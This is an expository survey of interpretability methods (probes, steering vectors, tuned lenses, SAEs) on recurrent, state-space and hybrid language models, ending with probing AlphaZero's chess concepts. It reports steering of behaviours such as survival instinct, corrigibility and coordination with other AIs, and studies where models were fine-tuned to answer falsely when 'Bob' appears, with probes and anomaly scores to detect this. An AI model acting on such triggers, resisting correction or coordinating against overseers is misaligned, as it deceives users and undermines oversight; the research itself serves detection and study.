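Decoding (1, 0.4) starts with the larger entry, which gives A. Subtracting A at scale 1 leaves (0, 0.4), whose larger entry gives B. For longer lists, the scale shrinks by the same factor at each position. That factor has to be below 0.5 so that all the later tokens together cannot outweigh an earlier one.

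A linear probe can read the first token by checking whether the first entry is above 0.7, but it cannot read the second. The four states lie on one straight line, and in order from BB to AA the second token is B, A, B, A, so no single threshold can separate the As from the Bs. Steering can still replace either token if the strength is right. Adding 0.4·(A − B) = (0.4, −0.4) replaces only the second token, changing AB into AA and BB into BA. Adding the same direction at strength 1 replaces only the first, changing BA into AA and BB into AB.

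An SAE with A and B as its features could reconstruct all four states exactly. But both features would be active for both AB and BA, and only their relative strengths would differ between the two. Someone who named the features from the inputs that activate them would identify the tokens but could easily miss how the network stores their positions.

The trained networks behaved like the toy model. With 64 units, a linear probe recovered the lists with an accuracy of 0.01, and a small nonlinear network did little better at 0.04. A probe that removed one token at a time reached 0.97. The network clearly used information that standard probes could not decode, which is the reverse of the usual gap between decodability and use.

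The scale-based edit is weaker evidence on its own because it also worked in the large networks, which do have separate subspaces, and because it can scale each unit differently rather than only change a vector's overall length. The case for the small networks rests on the failed subspace edits, the gradual gates and the probes together. The subspace edits are unlikely to have failed just because the networks were small. As a control, Csordás and colleagues trained 64-unit GRUs that did not receive their own outputs while repeating, and edits to pair subspaces reached 0.95.

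The same control complicates the explanation that networks store tokens by magnitude when they run short of dimensions. A list has 270 possible combinations of symbol and position, far more than 64 dimensions, yet the 64-unit networks without feedback repeated every list, and a linear probe decoded them with an accuracy of 0.89. Limited capacity seems to matter only in combination with feedback, which lets a network subtract each token after producing it. Language models also receive their own outputs, but they rarely need to recall a list strictly in order, and an onion representation gives no direct access to an item in the middle. The result is therefore a counterexample to the strong linear representation hypothesis, but it provides little evidence about how often language models depart from linear storage.

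### Newer recurrent networks

*Temporal superposition and feature geometry of RNNs under memory demands* (Sharma, Proca and colleagues, 2026) studies how small recurrent networks share limited space between features they must remember over time. To reproduce d features after a delay of τ steps, a network must track d(τ + 1) combinations of feature and age, so five features with a delay of three steps require 20. According to Shi and colleagues' summary, networks with a two-number state kept five features with no delay, three with a delay of one step, two with a delay of two, and one with any longer delay. A count of features alone therefore understates how much space a network needs when it must remember them. These networks dropped features when space ran short, rather than storing them in an onion representation.

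Researchers have also studied a convolutional LSTM that plays the puzzle Sokoban. Many recurrent language models have since moved to linear updates and, in some cases, matrix-valued memory. In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) returned to nonlinear updates at a much larger scale, training adapted LSTMs and GRUs with about 7 billion parameters on all positions of a text in parallel. These models predicted text slightly better than a transformer of similar size, with perplexities (lower is better) of 9.16 for the LSTM and 9.19 for the GRU, against 9.55 for the transformer. Mamba2 did better than all three, at 8.62.

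These models differ from the networks above in more than size. Danieli and colleagues replaced the attention in a transformer with recurrent cells and kept residual layers around them, so a tool could work on the residual stream without working on the recurrent state. They also removed the connections between different units inside each cell. In the GRU version, each entry of the state therefore evolves separately, and the one-dimensional calculation with λ applies to one entry at a time. If the guess about gates and single units is correct, concepts should align with single units particularly often in such a state. The experiments measured speed, text prediction and task accuracy, and did not test this.

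## Mamba and RWKV language models: tools applied to the residual stream

Researchers have mostly applied probes, steering vectors and SAEs to the residual streams of Mamba and RWKV rather than to their recurrent states. These experiments therefore test whether the tools work in models without attention, but not whether they work in models without a residual stream.

### Inside a Mamba block and an RWKV layer

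Let h_t be the stream's vector for token t. Leaving out normalisation, a Mamba block works as follows:

1. Mix nearby tokens: c_t = SiLU(conv(x_t, x_(t−1), x_(t−2), x_(t−3))), where x_t = W_in h_t and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU.
2. Update the recurrent state: s_t = A_t s_(t−1) + B_t c_t.
3. Read the state: y_t = C_t s_t + D ⊙ c_t.
4. Add the result to the stream: h_t + W_out(y_t ⊙ g_t), where the gate g_t = SiLU(W_g h_t) depends only on the current token's vector.

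Tokens exchange information in only two places. The convolution in step 1 covers four neighbouring tokens, and the state in step 2 carries information from the whole earlier text.

An RWKV layer has two parts, time mixing and channel mixing, and each adds its output to the residual stream. Time mixing updates a recurrent state with a simplified form of attention and moves most of the information between tokens. Channel mixing resembles a transformer's feed-forward step.

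Later layers read the residual stream when they update their recurrent states, so a steering vector added to the stream also changes those states indirectly. Barez and colleagues list as an open question how these states store information.

### Steering

Paulo and colleagues tested steering with the multiple-choice pairs that Panickssery and colleagues had used on Llama-2. The pairs cover seven behaviours: coordination with other AIs, corrigibility, hallucination, myopic reward (preferring short-term gains), survival instinct, sycophancy and refusal. Paulo and colleagues compared Mamba 2.8B with the transformer BTLM 3B, and RWKV-v5 7B with the transformer Llama-2 7B. The first comparison is better controlled because Mamba and BTLM were trained on the same pretraining text and chat data.

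Steering worked best in the middle layers of all four models. The largest change in the probability of a behaviour was about 0.15 in Mamba, for survival instinct, and about 0.2 in BTLM, for hallucination. Sycophancy and refusal hardly changed in either model. Sycophancy had also been difficult to steer in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, so recurrence is probably not why it hardly changed in Mamba. RWKV responded less strongly than Llama 2 for some behaviours but more consistently. In Llama 2, a larger multiplier did not always produce a larger effect.

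These sizes are only roughly comparable. Typical activations are much longer in some models than in others, so Paulo and colleagues did not scale the vectors to a common length. As a result, the same multiplier can steer one model more strongly than another. They also reported the best layer for each multiplier, which exaggerates effects when the results are noisy. They had expected recurrent models to be easier to steer because the state compresses all the earlier text, but the results from the residual stream don't support this. Steering the state as well increased the effect slightly.

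Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, multiplied activations inside the state-space block instead of adding a vector to the residual stream. This raised scores by an average of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks. However, in Mamba-130M they multiplied 668 of 768 candidate "subspaces" by 2 or 5, which is closer to amplifying a layer than to steering one concept. They also aimed to improve performance rather than to change a behaviour such as corrigibility.

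### The tuned lens

The tuned lens is a refinement of the logit lens. In a residual network, the output scores are

LayerNorm(h(l) + everything the later layers add) W_U

where W_U is the readout matrix. The logit lens leaves out the later layers' contributions:

LogitLens(h(l)) = LayerNorm(h(l)) W_U

The tuned lens first applies a learned matrix A_l and vector b_l, one pair for each layer:

TunedLens(h(l)) = LogitLens(A_l h(l) + b_l)

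Training makes the resulting word probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. It needs text but no concept labels.

Suppose, ignoring normalisation, that the readout uses an activation's first entry as the score for "cat" and its second as the score for "dog". A middle layer's activation is (1, 2), and the later layers add (3, −1), giving (4, 1). The model therefore answers "cat", but the logit lens gives "dog" at the middle layer. "Dog" could be a real interim prediction, or the middle layer could store the scores in a different order. If the later layers usually reverse the order, the tuned lens learns a matrix that swaps the entries, giving (2, 1), which means "cat".

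Both lenses rely on pre-norm residual blocks, which normalise only the input to each layer's own computation:

h(l+1) = h(l) + F(LayerNorm(h(l)))

Mamba, RWKV and almost all recent transformers are pre-norm, so each block adds its output to the old vector h(l), which passes through unchanged. The original transformer was post-norm, with h(l+1) = LayerNorm(h(l) + F(h(l))). This normalises the whole stream after every block, so the final vector is not a plain sum of h(l) and later additions. In the extended version of *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), Paulo and colleagues say it is unclear whether the reasoning behind the lens applies to post-norm networks.

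Paulo and colleagues trained tuned lenses for three sizes of Mamba and for a 3-billion-parameter RWKV-v4. As in transformers, the tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth. The main difference was in Mamba's early layers, where the lenses mostly returned the input token. Paulo and colleagues attribute this to Mamba using the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into scores. An early vector is still close to the input token's own vector, so that token scores highest. If they are right, a transformer that shares the matrix should behave similarly.

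### Models trained to answer falsely

A probe for truth would be most useful when a model's output is false. To create such cases, Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of Mamba 2.8B and BTLM 3B on each of eleven yes-or-no tasks. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". The researchers then trained probes on easy Alice examples and tested them on hard Bob examples.

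The measure is the AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true example above a randomly chosen false one. Chance is 0.5. The averages over the eleven tasks were as follows:

| Probe | Mamba | BTLM |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Difference in means | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 0.71 | 0.70 |

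Mamba's apparent advantage over the transformer BTLM depends heavily on one task. Almost half of the gap for logistic regression comes from multiplication, where the probe scored 0.83 in Mamba and 0.48 in BTLM. Without that task, the averages are 0.75 and 0.71. Difference-in-means probes scored 0.87 and 0.85 on multiplication, so a linear probe could read the correct answer in BTLM too. The paper's main table gives a much larger gap, 0.76 against 0.52, for logistic regression on contrast pairs (the same question with each of two answers), but the 0.52 seems to be an error because BTLM's per-task results in the extended version average 0.71.

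Contrast-consistent search uses no labels to find a direction along which a statement and its negation receive opposite truth values. When Paulo and colleagues trained it on Alice and Bob examples together, its AUROC fell to 0.54 in both Mamba and the transformer, so the method has the same weakness in both.

They also used the probes to detect when a model had switched to false answers. For each example, they combined the probe's outputs at all layers into a vector x. They fitted a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ to the easy Alice examples, and then measured how far a new example was from it:

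d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

A large distance marks an example as unusual. With logistic probes, this score separated hard Bob examples from hard Alice examples with an average AUROC of 0.79 in Mamba and 0.84 in BTLM. Most of this gap also comes from one task, natural-language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), where the AUROC was 0.60 in Mamba and 1.00 in BTLM. There was only one fine-tuned model per task and architecture, so neither the better probe scores nor the worse anomaly scores are good evidence that the architecture matters.

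### Matching SAE features between models

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, used SAEs to compare what a transformer and a Mamba model represent. They chose Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, which have the same tokenizer, training text and stream width, and trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the activations after each layer. They ran both models on a million tokens of web text. For each Pythia feature, they searched all layers of Mamba for the feature whose activations had the highest correlation with its own. A correlation of 1 means the two activations rise and fall together exactly.

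Two SAEs can differ even when the architecture is the same, so they repeated the search with two closer comparisons:

| Pythia features compared with | Mean best correlation |
|---|---|
| Features of Mamba | 0.74 |
| Features of a second Pythia trained from another random seed | 0.76 |
| Features of a second set of SAEs on the same Pythia | 0.81 |

Replacing the transformer with Mamba reduced the average match by only 0.02 more than retraining the transformer did. Individual neurons, in contrast, had almost no similarity between the two models. The same test gave slightly lower results on RWKV than on Mamba.

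The comparison slightly favours Mamba because its 24 layers offer twice as many candidates for each match as Pythia's 12. The high average also depends partly on simple features. Those with correlations near 1 typically respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark. Both models receive the same tokens, so such features could match even if the models process text differently. Features for more complex patterns usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, and most of those below 0.2 had no clear meaning. But complexity also lowered the match between the two Pythias. When Wang and colleagues subtracted each feature's best correlation in the second Pythia from its best correlation in Mamba, 90% of the differences were between −0.22 and 0.14.

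*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, 2026) reports that 99.98% of Mamba-130M's features align with a feature in Pythia-70M. It counts two features as aligned if their Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on which both are active divided by the number on which at least one is, exceeds 0.35. The best matches ranged from 0.234 to 0.411, so even the closest pair was active together on only 41% of the tokens on which either was active.

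Nagaraj and colleagues chose the threshold after seeing this range and did not measure how much overlap would occur by chance. That overlap can be large if features are often active. Two unrelated features that are each active on 52% of tokens will both be active on about 27%, and at least one will be active on about 77%, which gives a similarity of 0.35. SAE features should be active much less often than that, but the study counted every activation above zero, however weak. The Pythia dictionary was also larger, with 32,768 features against 12,288, so each Mamba feature had more possible matches. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge both problems and leave a random baseline to future work. Without one, the 99.98% is weak evidence of how similar the models are, and the smaller gaps that Wang and colleagues measured are much better evidence.

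### A one-token delay

Similar features can arise from different computations, so Wang and colleagues also studied induction, in which a model that has seen the tokens A B earlier in a text predicts B when A appears again. In a transformer, one attention head copies information about A to the position of B. When A appears again, a second head finds that position and copies B.

To find the corresponding steps in Mamba, they replaced parts of its computation with values from a text that had another token in place of B, and measured the fall in B's output score. Replacing the state at layer 17 lowered the score by 8 to 10 points, far more than at any other layer. Replacing the input to that layer's state, c_t in the equations above, had no effect at B's own position but lowered the score by 9 to 17 points one token later. Replacing x_t, the input to the convolution, did affect the score at B's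 own position.

The convolution thus combines A and B, and the result enters the state one token late. Wang and colleagues found the same delay in a task about identifying people in a sentence, but they don't know why it occurs. The delay affects where tools should be applied, because an edit to the stream at B can reach the state through the convolution, but an edit to the state's input at B would miss the information.

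### Function vectors in hybrid models

Some newer language models combine attention with state-space layers. Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, studied which of these parts carry function vectors. A function vector represents a task that a model has inferred from examples in its prompt, such as naming a country's capital. Adding the vector while the model processes a prompt without examples can make the model perform the task.

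The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They included two transformers, Mamba, Mamba2 and two hybrids: Hymba, which runs attention and Mamba side by side in each layer, and Zamba2, which inserts an attention layer after every six Mamba2 layers. The procedure was as follows:

1. For each task, average the output of every attention or state-space head at the last token of prompts with ten examples.
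2. Give the model prompts with shuffled answers, replace one head's output with its average, and measure how much the correct answer's score rises.
3. Take the heads with the largest effects, add their averages to runs on prompts without examples, and compare the result with adding vectors for other heads.

This worked in the transformers, Mamba and both hybrids, at least for tasks that rely on stored facts or word knowledge. In the hybrids, most of the improvement came from the attention heads, though Hymba improved further when Wang, Tse and Zhu also added vectors in its Mamba part. For tasks that require understanding a passage, such as classifying its sentiment, the results were less consistent, and steering the state-space parts of the hybrids worsened performance.

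Mamba2 barely responded to added function vectors, although replacing the outputs of its top heads with an average over all tasks hurt its performance about as much as in other models. These heads evidently affect performance, but perhaps not by representing the task. Wang, Tse and Zhu suggest that each head may be too small to do so. Their method treats the whole state-space output of a Mamba layer as one head but divides a Mamba2 layer into many, so the difference between the two may partly reflect the size of the edit. The models were also trained on different data, so it is hard to attribute any of these differences to architecture alone.

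### SAEs on genomic models

Hyena models replace most or all attention with long convolutions, which give each position a learned weighted sum of the current and earlier positions. According to *Transformer models in genomics*, HyenaDNA combines these convolutions with input-dependent gates and was trained on the human genome one nucleotide (DNA letter) at a time.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models*, Guan, He and Zhang (2025) trained an SAE with 8,192 features on HyenaDNA's third layer. They compared the features with known binding sites of transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on and off. Some features had fairly high precision, meaning most of their activations fell on the right kind of site, but their recall, the share of those sites where they were active, varied. Other features responded to single nucleotides, which is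 less surprising because the network receives these as its input.

Evo 2 is a much larger DNA model, with versions of 7 and 40 billion parameters. It combines three kinds of convolution with some attention, so it is weaker evidence than HyenaDNA that SAEs can work without attention. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained an SAE on layer 26 and searched for features that were more active in DNA containing a known element. They found features for the boundaries of exons (the parts of a gene that remain in its final RNA), protein structures such as helices, and prophages (viral genomes inserted into bacterial DNA). The exon features also worked on the woolly mammoth genome, which was not in the training data.

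The prophage feature was also active on CRISPR spacers, short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria keep as a record of past infections. It stayed active when Brixi and colleagues scrambled the spacers' sequences, so it cannot simply be recognising memorised viral DNA. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, tested the same feature on other genomes. The feature picked out prophages cleanly in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. Its average score was 0.636, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained with labels on Evo 2.

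## The recurrent memory of state-space and hybrid language models

A probe on the residual stream reads one vector per token, but a recurrent language model also carries information from token to token in its recurrent state. In many recent models this state is a matrix, and each token's query retrieves only part of it. The rest does not enter the residual stream at that token.

### The Gated DeltaNet update

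Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, introduced a recurrent layer called Gated DeltaNet. For each token, the layer computes three vectors: a key k_t, a value v_t and a query q_t. The state S_t is a matrix that stores values under keys:

- update: S_t = α_t S_(t−1)(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ
- read: o_t = S_t q_t

The last term of the update is the token's write. Row i of v_t k_tᵀ is the key multiplied by the i-th entry of the value, so all rows are multiples of the key and the write is a rank-1 matrix. The writing strength β_t, between 0 and 1, scales the write. The forget gate α_t, also between 0 and 1, shrinks the whole old state. The factor in brackets removes part of what the state holds under the current key. Mamba-2 lacks this factor, so it can only remove old content by shrinking all stored values equally.

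For a small example, take keys and values with two numbers each and set every forget gate to 0.5. A semicolon separates the rows of the state:

| Token | Key | Value | β | State afterwards | Result of query (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (4, 0) | 1 | [4 0; 0 0] | (4, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 6) | 1 | [2 0; 0 6] | (2, 0) |
| 3 | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | 0.5 | [0.5 0; 1 3] | (0.5, 1) |

The first token writes a 4. The second token uses a perpendicular key, so only the forget gate affects the first write, halving it to 2. The third token reuses the first key, which removes half of that 2. The gate halves the remainder to 0.5, and the new write adds (0, 1).

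If the second token's query is (1, 0), the layer adds information only about (2, 0) to the residual stream. The 6 is in memory, but it doesn't affect the stream until a later query has a component along (0, 1). A probe on the stream might have found the 6 at the token that wrote it to memory, but it may not find it at the current token.

### Models that use such layers

Qwen3.5, a family of open models that Alibaba released in February 2026, relies mainly on Gated DeltaNet. According to Qwen's description, the 0.8-billion-parameter model has 24 layers, in a repeating pattern of three Gated DeltaNet layers and one attention layer. The 4-billion-parameter version has 32 layers in the same pattern, and the blog post *Qwen3.5* reports roughly the same ratio for the 397-billion-parameter flagship. Each Gated DeltaNet layer of the smallest model has 16 heads, and each head keeps a 128-by-128 matrix,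 so the layer holds 262,144 numbers, compared with 1,024 in the residual stream.

Other open hybrids include Nemotron-H, Kimi Linear and IBM's Granite 4.0, which combines Mamba-2 with a few attention layers. The update rules are still changing. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026), for example, separates erasing from writing and does slightly better than the original Gated DeltaNet with a state of the same size.

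An experiment on Qwen3.5-9B shows that the recurrent state can hold information that the residual stream lacks. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave the model a list of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. They ran the model up to the second-to-last token on two prompts with the same list but different questions. Then they copied the recurrent states of three neighbouring Gated DeltaNet layers from the first run into the second and let the model process the last token normally. The model answered the first prompt's question in 99% of cases. When they replaced the input to these layers at the last token and left the states alone, the answer never changed.

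Until the last token, these states held information about which key to look up. The layers then passed it into the residual stream, where the next attention layer used it to find the value. Zeng and colleagues could also redirect the answer by copying the three layers' combined output at the last token, but copying the output of any single layer had no effect. In the 27-billion-parameter model, they had to copy the outputs of several such groups of layers. So an edit to one layer's state may fail even if the layers' states together contain the relevant information.

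### Steering the state

Paulo and colleagues also steered the state, using the same kind of average difference as for the residual stream. In RWKV-v5, the state is a set of matrices, one per head. In Mamba, they also used the recent inputs that the convolution keeps. Adding this difference changed how often both models chose the answers that showed a behaviour. Steering the state and the residual stream together usually had a slightly larger effect than steering either alone, but the combined effect was always smaller than the sum of the two, probably because steering the stream already changes the state. For survival instinct in Mamba, adding state steering to stream steering slightly reduced the effect.

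Steering the recurrent state may take fewer interventions than steering the residual stream. Residual steering adds a vector at every token as the model generates text, whereas Paulo and colleagues changed RWKV's state once, just before the answer. When they added the difference between "Use French" and "Write in English", the model generated a story about dogs in French. When they added the difference between hate and love, the dogs in the story became sullen and unwelcoming. These are individual examples without a success rate. As in an LSTM, how long such a change lasts depends on the update, because forget gates shrink it and later writes to the state may erase parts of it.

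### WriteSAE: a dictionary of writes

An average difference between states mixes the traces of many writes. Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, tried to isolate single writes with a sparse autoencoder whose features are matrices:

Ŝ = M + Σ a_i v_i w_iᵀ

M is the average state, a_i is the strength of feature i, and the encoder keeps only the 32 largest strengths. Each feature v_i w_iᵀ is a rank-1 matrix to match the model's own writes, which are also rank-1. A standard SAE could treat the state as a list of 16,384 numbers, but one of its features might then combine many writes and could not directly replace a single write. A rank-1 feature has the right shape and needs only 256 numbers. Restricting features to rank 1 raised the reconstruction error by 8% or less in the first and ninth layers that Young tested, but by 75% in layer 17.

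Young trained these SAEs on states that Qwen3.5-0.8B produced while reading 5,000 web texts, with a separate SAE for each head. The main test asks whether a feature can replace a write:

1. At a token where the SAE is active, take the feature with the largest strength.
2. Remove the model's own write from the state and insert the feature at that strength.
3. Let the model continue, and measure the KL divergence between its new and original word probabilities. It is zero if nothing has changed.
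4. Repeat the run with the write deleted, and again with a random rank-1 matrix at the same strength.

The feature changed the output less than deletion did at 92.4% of 4,851 positions in the Qwen model and at 88.1% of 2,500 positions in Mamba-2-370M. These are the median divergences:

| Model and layer | Feature | Deletion | Random matrix | Feature better than deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 1 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9% |
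| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 9 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 17 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3% |
| Mamba-2-370M, layer 24 | 0.97 | 1.62 | 2.32 | 88.1% |

The Qwen figures come from one head per layer, but the other active heads in layer 9 gave similar results, between 83% and 93%. Deletion is an easy standard to beat, however, and the features are still far from equivalent to the original writes. In layer 9, a replacement changed the model's top prediction at about 40% of positions, compared with 63 to 70% for a deletion.

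It is also unclear how much the special dictionary contributes. Young trained a standard SAE on the flattened state, reduced its reconstruction to the closest rank-1 matrix and inserted that matrix instead. In Qwen's layer 9, this did better than deletion at 91.4% of positions, compared with 91.3% for WriteSAE. In Mamba-2, WriteSAE did better by about 7 percentage points. The inserted matrix has to match the shape of a write, but a standard SAE with a conversion step can sometimes produce such a matrix.

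### Predicting and changing the output

Young also derived a formula for how adding a feature to the state changes the score of a possible next token:

change in score ≈ G × (w_i · q_t) × (v_i · u)

G is the product of the forget gates between the write and the later token t, w_i · q_t measures how well that token's query matches the feature's key, and u is the next token's row in the readout matrix. If the first write in the earlier example is the feature and u is (1, 0), a query of (1, 0) at the second token gives 0.5 × 1 × 4 = 2, which is correct. At the third token, the formula gives 0.25 × 1 × 4 = 1, but only 0.5 of the write remains. The formula is too high because it omits erasing by later tokens that use the same key, so it should work best for features whose keys are nearly perpendicular to later keys.

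The formula matched measured changes with a median R² of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit. Young calls this a prediction without fitted parameters in the main text but, according to the appendix, fitted G separately for each combination of prompt, feature and token. The fit was good only for the tokens to which the model gave the highest probabilities, and R² fell to about 0.05 for the token ranked fiftieth. In a direct test on 2,000 edits, the formula correctly predicted whether an edit would raise or lower a score 84.6% of the time, but the correlation between the predicted and measured sizes of the changes was only 0.16.

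A correct direction can be enough to change the generated text. For a chosen target token, Young mapped its readout row back through the head's output matrix to find a value that should raise the token's score. For targets that the model initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th, writing this value at three consecutive positions, at three times the size of the model's own writes, raised the share of 20-token continuations containing the target from 33.3% to 100%. The 300 trials came from only 30 prompts, each edited at five positions. Targets from three other groups started at much lower ranks and never appeared, so the overall share rose from 8.3% to 25.0%. Doubling the size of the edit reduced the overall share to 16.7%.

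Young believes this is the first reported steering of such a memory, although Paulo and colleagues had steered the states of Mamba and RWKV in 2024. The edit takes its direction from the model's own output matrices, not from the SAE's features. It shows that writing to the state can promote a particular word, which is a weaker result than controlling a concept or a behaviour.

Another experiment did use learned features. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, Young amplified layer-9 features that were more active at sentence boundaries, and the average number of line breaks in 400 tokens fell from 16.8 to 11.2. With stronger amplification, it fell only to 13.4. A similar attempt with proper-noun features in one head of layer 12 did not change the share of capitalised words.

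### Where WriteSAE fails

In the same head of the 4-billion-parameter model, replacement worked no better than chance, beating deletion at only 48% of 600 positions. This SAE nevertheless reconstructed states more accurately than the one for the small model. Young attributes the result to SAE training, which rewards reconstructing the whole state and does not require features to resemble individual writes.

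Results from DeltaNet, an earlier design without a forget gate, are consistent with this explanation. Some of its features were almost parallel to the model's writes (cosine similarity 0.997), yet replacement did better than deletion at only 48.3% of positions. Without a forget gate, old writes build up, so a feature can match their accumulated direction without matching the latest write. In RWKV-7, replacement did better than deletion at 45.3% of positions. The replacement test succeeded in two of the five models on which Young ran it, both with fewer than a billion parameters.

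Neither the formula nor the generation edit worked in Mamba-2. The formula's R² was −0.07, which is worse than always predicting the average change, and 3,600 attempted edits did not make the target tokens appear more often. Young attributes this to a different gate and describes Mamba-2's writes as diagonal matrices. But Yang and colleagues give its update as

S_t = α_t S_(t−1) + v_t k_tᵀ

which has a single forget gate and a rank-1 write, like Gated DeltaNet. Since nothing in this update erases individual values, the part of the formula that describes the state should fit Mamba-2 at least as well. The failure may come from later layers or from how Young represented the writes. It also weakens the claim that the rank of a model's writes determines how well the method works.

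When Young retrained the SAE from other random seeds, fewer than 1% of features recurred with a cosine similarity above 0.9, although the number of features that resembled the model's writes varied by only 4 to 12%. Researchers would probably have to work out again what each feature responds to after retraining, which makes it hard to build a lasting monitor from individual features. In the main SAE, only 316 of 2,048 features were ever active on the validation texts.

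### Activation subspace bottlenecks

Mohan and colleagues (ICML 2026) looked for activations to amplify at a bottleneck, a place where a model forces too much information through too few activations. They found one in layer 20 of Mamba-130M and selected activations there that varied strongly with Mamba's step size, which controls how much each new token updates the state. They then set each one to zero, measured how prediction accuracy changed, and used the results to decide which ones to amplify.

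Mohan and colleagues got their average gain of 8.27% from a very broad intervention, which amplified 77% of the layer's 768 "subspaces". The first selection kept 668 subspaces, and the final procedure multiplied 435 by 5 and another 155 by 2.

The SAE that Mohan and colleagues trained compresses 768 numbers to 230 instead of expanding them into a larger dictionary. They describe it as a compact summary of the activations and relate its features to properties such as activation strength and token position, rather than to named concepts that could be used for steering.

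Some results also cast doubt on the bottleneck explanation. Setting all the selected subspaces to zero together raised accuracy on general text from 63.5% to 78.0%, although removing most of them individually had lowered it. Removing the whole layer's activations raised it to 77.0%. If amplifying and deleting the same activations both help, the gain from amplification is weak evidence that they carry useful information that the model had suppressed. On IFEval, an instruction-following test, the paper reports a gain of 17.5% in one place, but its comparison of steering targets shows 72.5% accuracy both with and without steering.

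## AlphaZero and human chess concepts

Most of the language models and image classifiers in the previous sections learned from texts, photos or labels that people made, which could explain why their activations contain human concepts. AlphaZero learned chess without such data, by playing against itself. If probes find human concepts in its network, those concepts are probably useful for winning at chess rather than just common in human data.

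### The network and its training

The input is a stack of 8-by-8 grids that show where each kind of piece stands, now and in the seven preceding positions. It passes through 20 residual blocks:

z(l) = ReLU(z(l−1) + g(z(l−1)))

Here g consists of two convolutions. Each block computes 256 numbers per square, or 16,384 in total. The last block's output goes into two small networks. The policy output gives a probability for each possible move, and the value output predicts the result of the game.

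The network starts with random weights and trains as follows:

1. Before each move, a tree search runs 800 simulations. The policy output suggests which moves to explore, and the value output evaluates the positions that the search reaches.
2. The program chooses a move according to how often the search visited it.
3. Training moves the policy output towards the search's visit frequencies and the value output towards the actual result of the game.
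4. After every 1,000 training steps, the updated network takes over the self-play games.

### Probing every block and checkpoint

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) trained such a network for a million steps and probed it throughout. They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. They took 93 concepts, such as material, mobility and king safety, from the handwritten evaluation function of the chess program Stockfish 8, and programmed 116 more, such as forks and pins. Software could therefore label every position.

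The positions came from 100,000 human games and were the same for every checkpoint, so any change in a probe's accuracy had to come from the network. For each concept, block and checkpoint, McGrath and colleagues fitted a linear probe by minimising

mean of (w·z + b − c)² + λ(‖w‖₁ + |b|)

where c is the concept's value. For yes-or-no concepts, they passed w·z + b through a sigmoid first. The penalty sets most of the 16,384 weights to zero, which reduces overfitting. They scored the probes on new positions with r². For yes-or-no concepts, the score was twice the accuracy minus 1, so guessing scored 0.

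The study used two controls. Probes trained on the board input measured how much the network's computation added, and probes trained to predict random numbers tested whether a probe could fit an arbitrary target.

The results differed widely between concepts:

| Concept | Result |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's overall evaluation | r² above 0.75 after 10 blocks, from 64,000 training steps |
| Whether the opponent threatens mate in one | Accuracy rises throughout the network |
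| Threats, and the imbalance between piece types | r² peaks in an early block, then drops sharply |
| Number of own pawns on squares of the own bishop's colour | Low everywhere |
| One side's piece count | Easy to predict even from the input |

The result for mate threats suggests that the network itself evaluates the opponent's possible replies, rather than leaving this entirely to the search. Where r² drops in later blocks, the network may have discarded the information or stored it nonlinearly. Many low-scoring concepts involve pawns, perhaps because there are more pawns than any other type of piece and the penalty favors probes that use few squares.

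Many concepts became easier to decode from about 32,000 training steps. In a separate test, McGrath and colleagues predicted the network's value output from the concepts. Material began to contribute to the prediction at about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at about 32,000. Standard openings appeared between 25,000 and 60,000 steps. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, compared games between checkpoints before seeing these results. He thought the network understood material much better at 32,000 steps than at 16,000, and king safety better at 64,000 than at 32,000. A second training run showed a similar order. The probes seem to track something relevant to play, but these results don't show that the network uses the particular directions the probes found.

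McGrath and colleagues caution that a probe may have found something that merely accompanies the concept. They also point out that a low probe score does not prove a concept is absent. For example, if one of the 256 channels marks the opponent's queen whenever it can be captured, a sparse probe may keep weights only for the squares where this happens most often, and so miss other cases that the network also represents.

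A probe can also score low because AlphaZero and Stockfish evaluate positions differently. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe's prediction was furthest from Stockfish's evaluation. In all 12 where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish automatically searches further during exchanges, so its evaluation function does not need to allow for the next capture.

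The researchers considered editing AlphaZero's activations to test whether it uses the concepts, but worried that this would push the network into states it never normally reaches. It is also hard to change one concept on the board without changing another. If a queen is pinned to its king, for example, moving the queen out of danger exposes the king to check.

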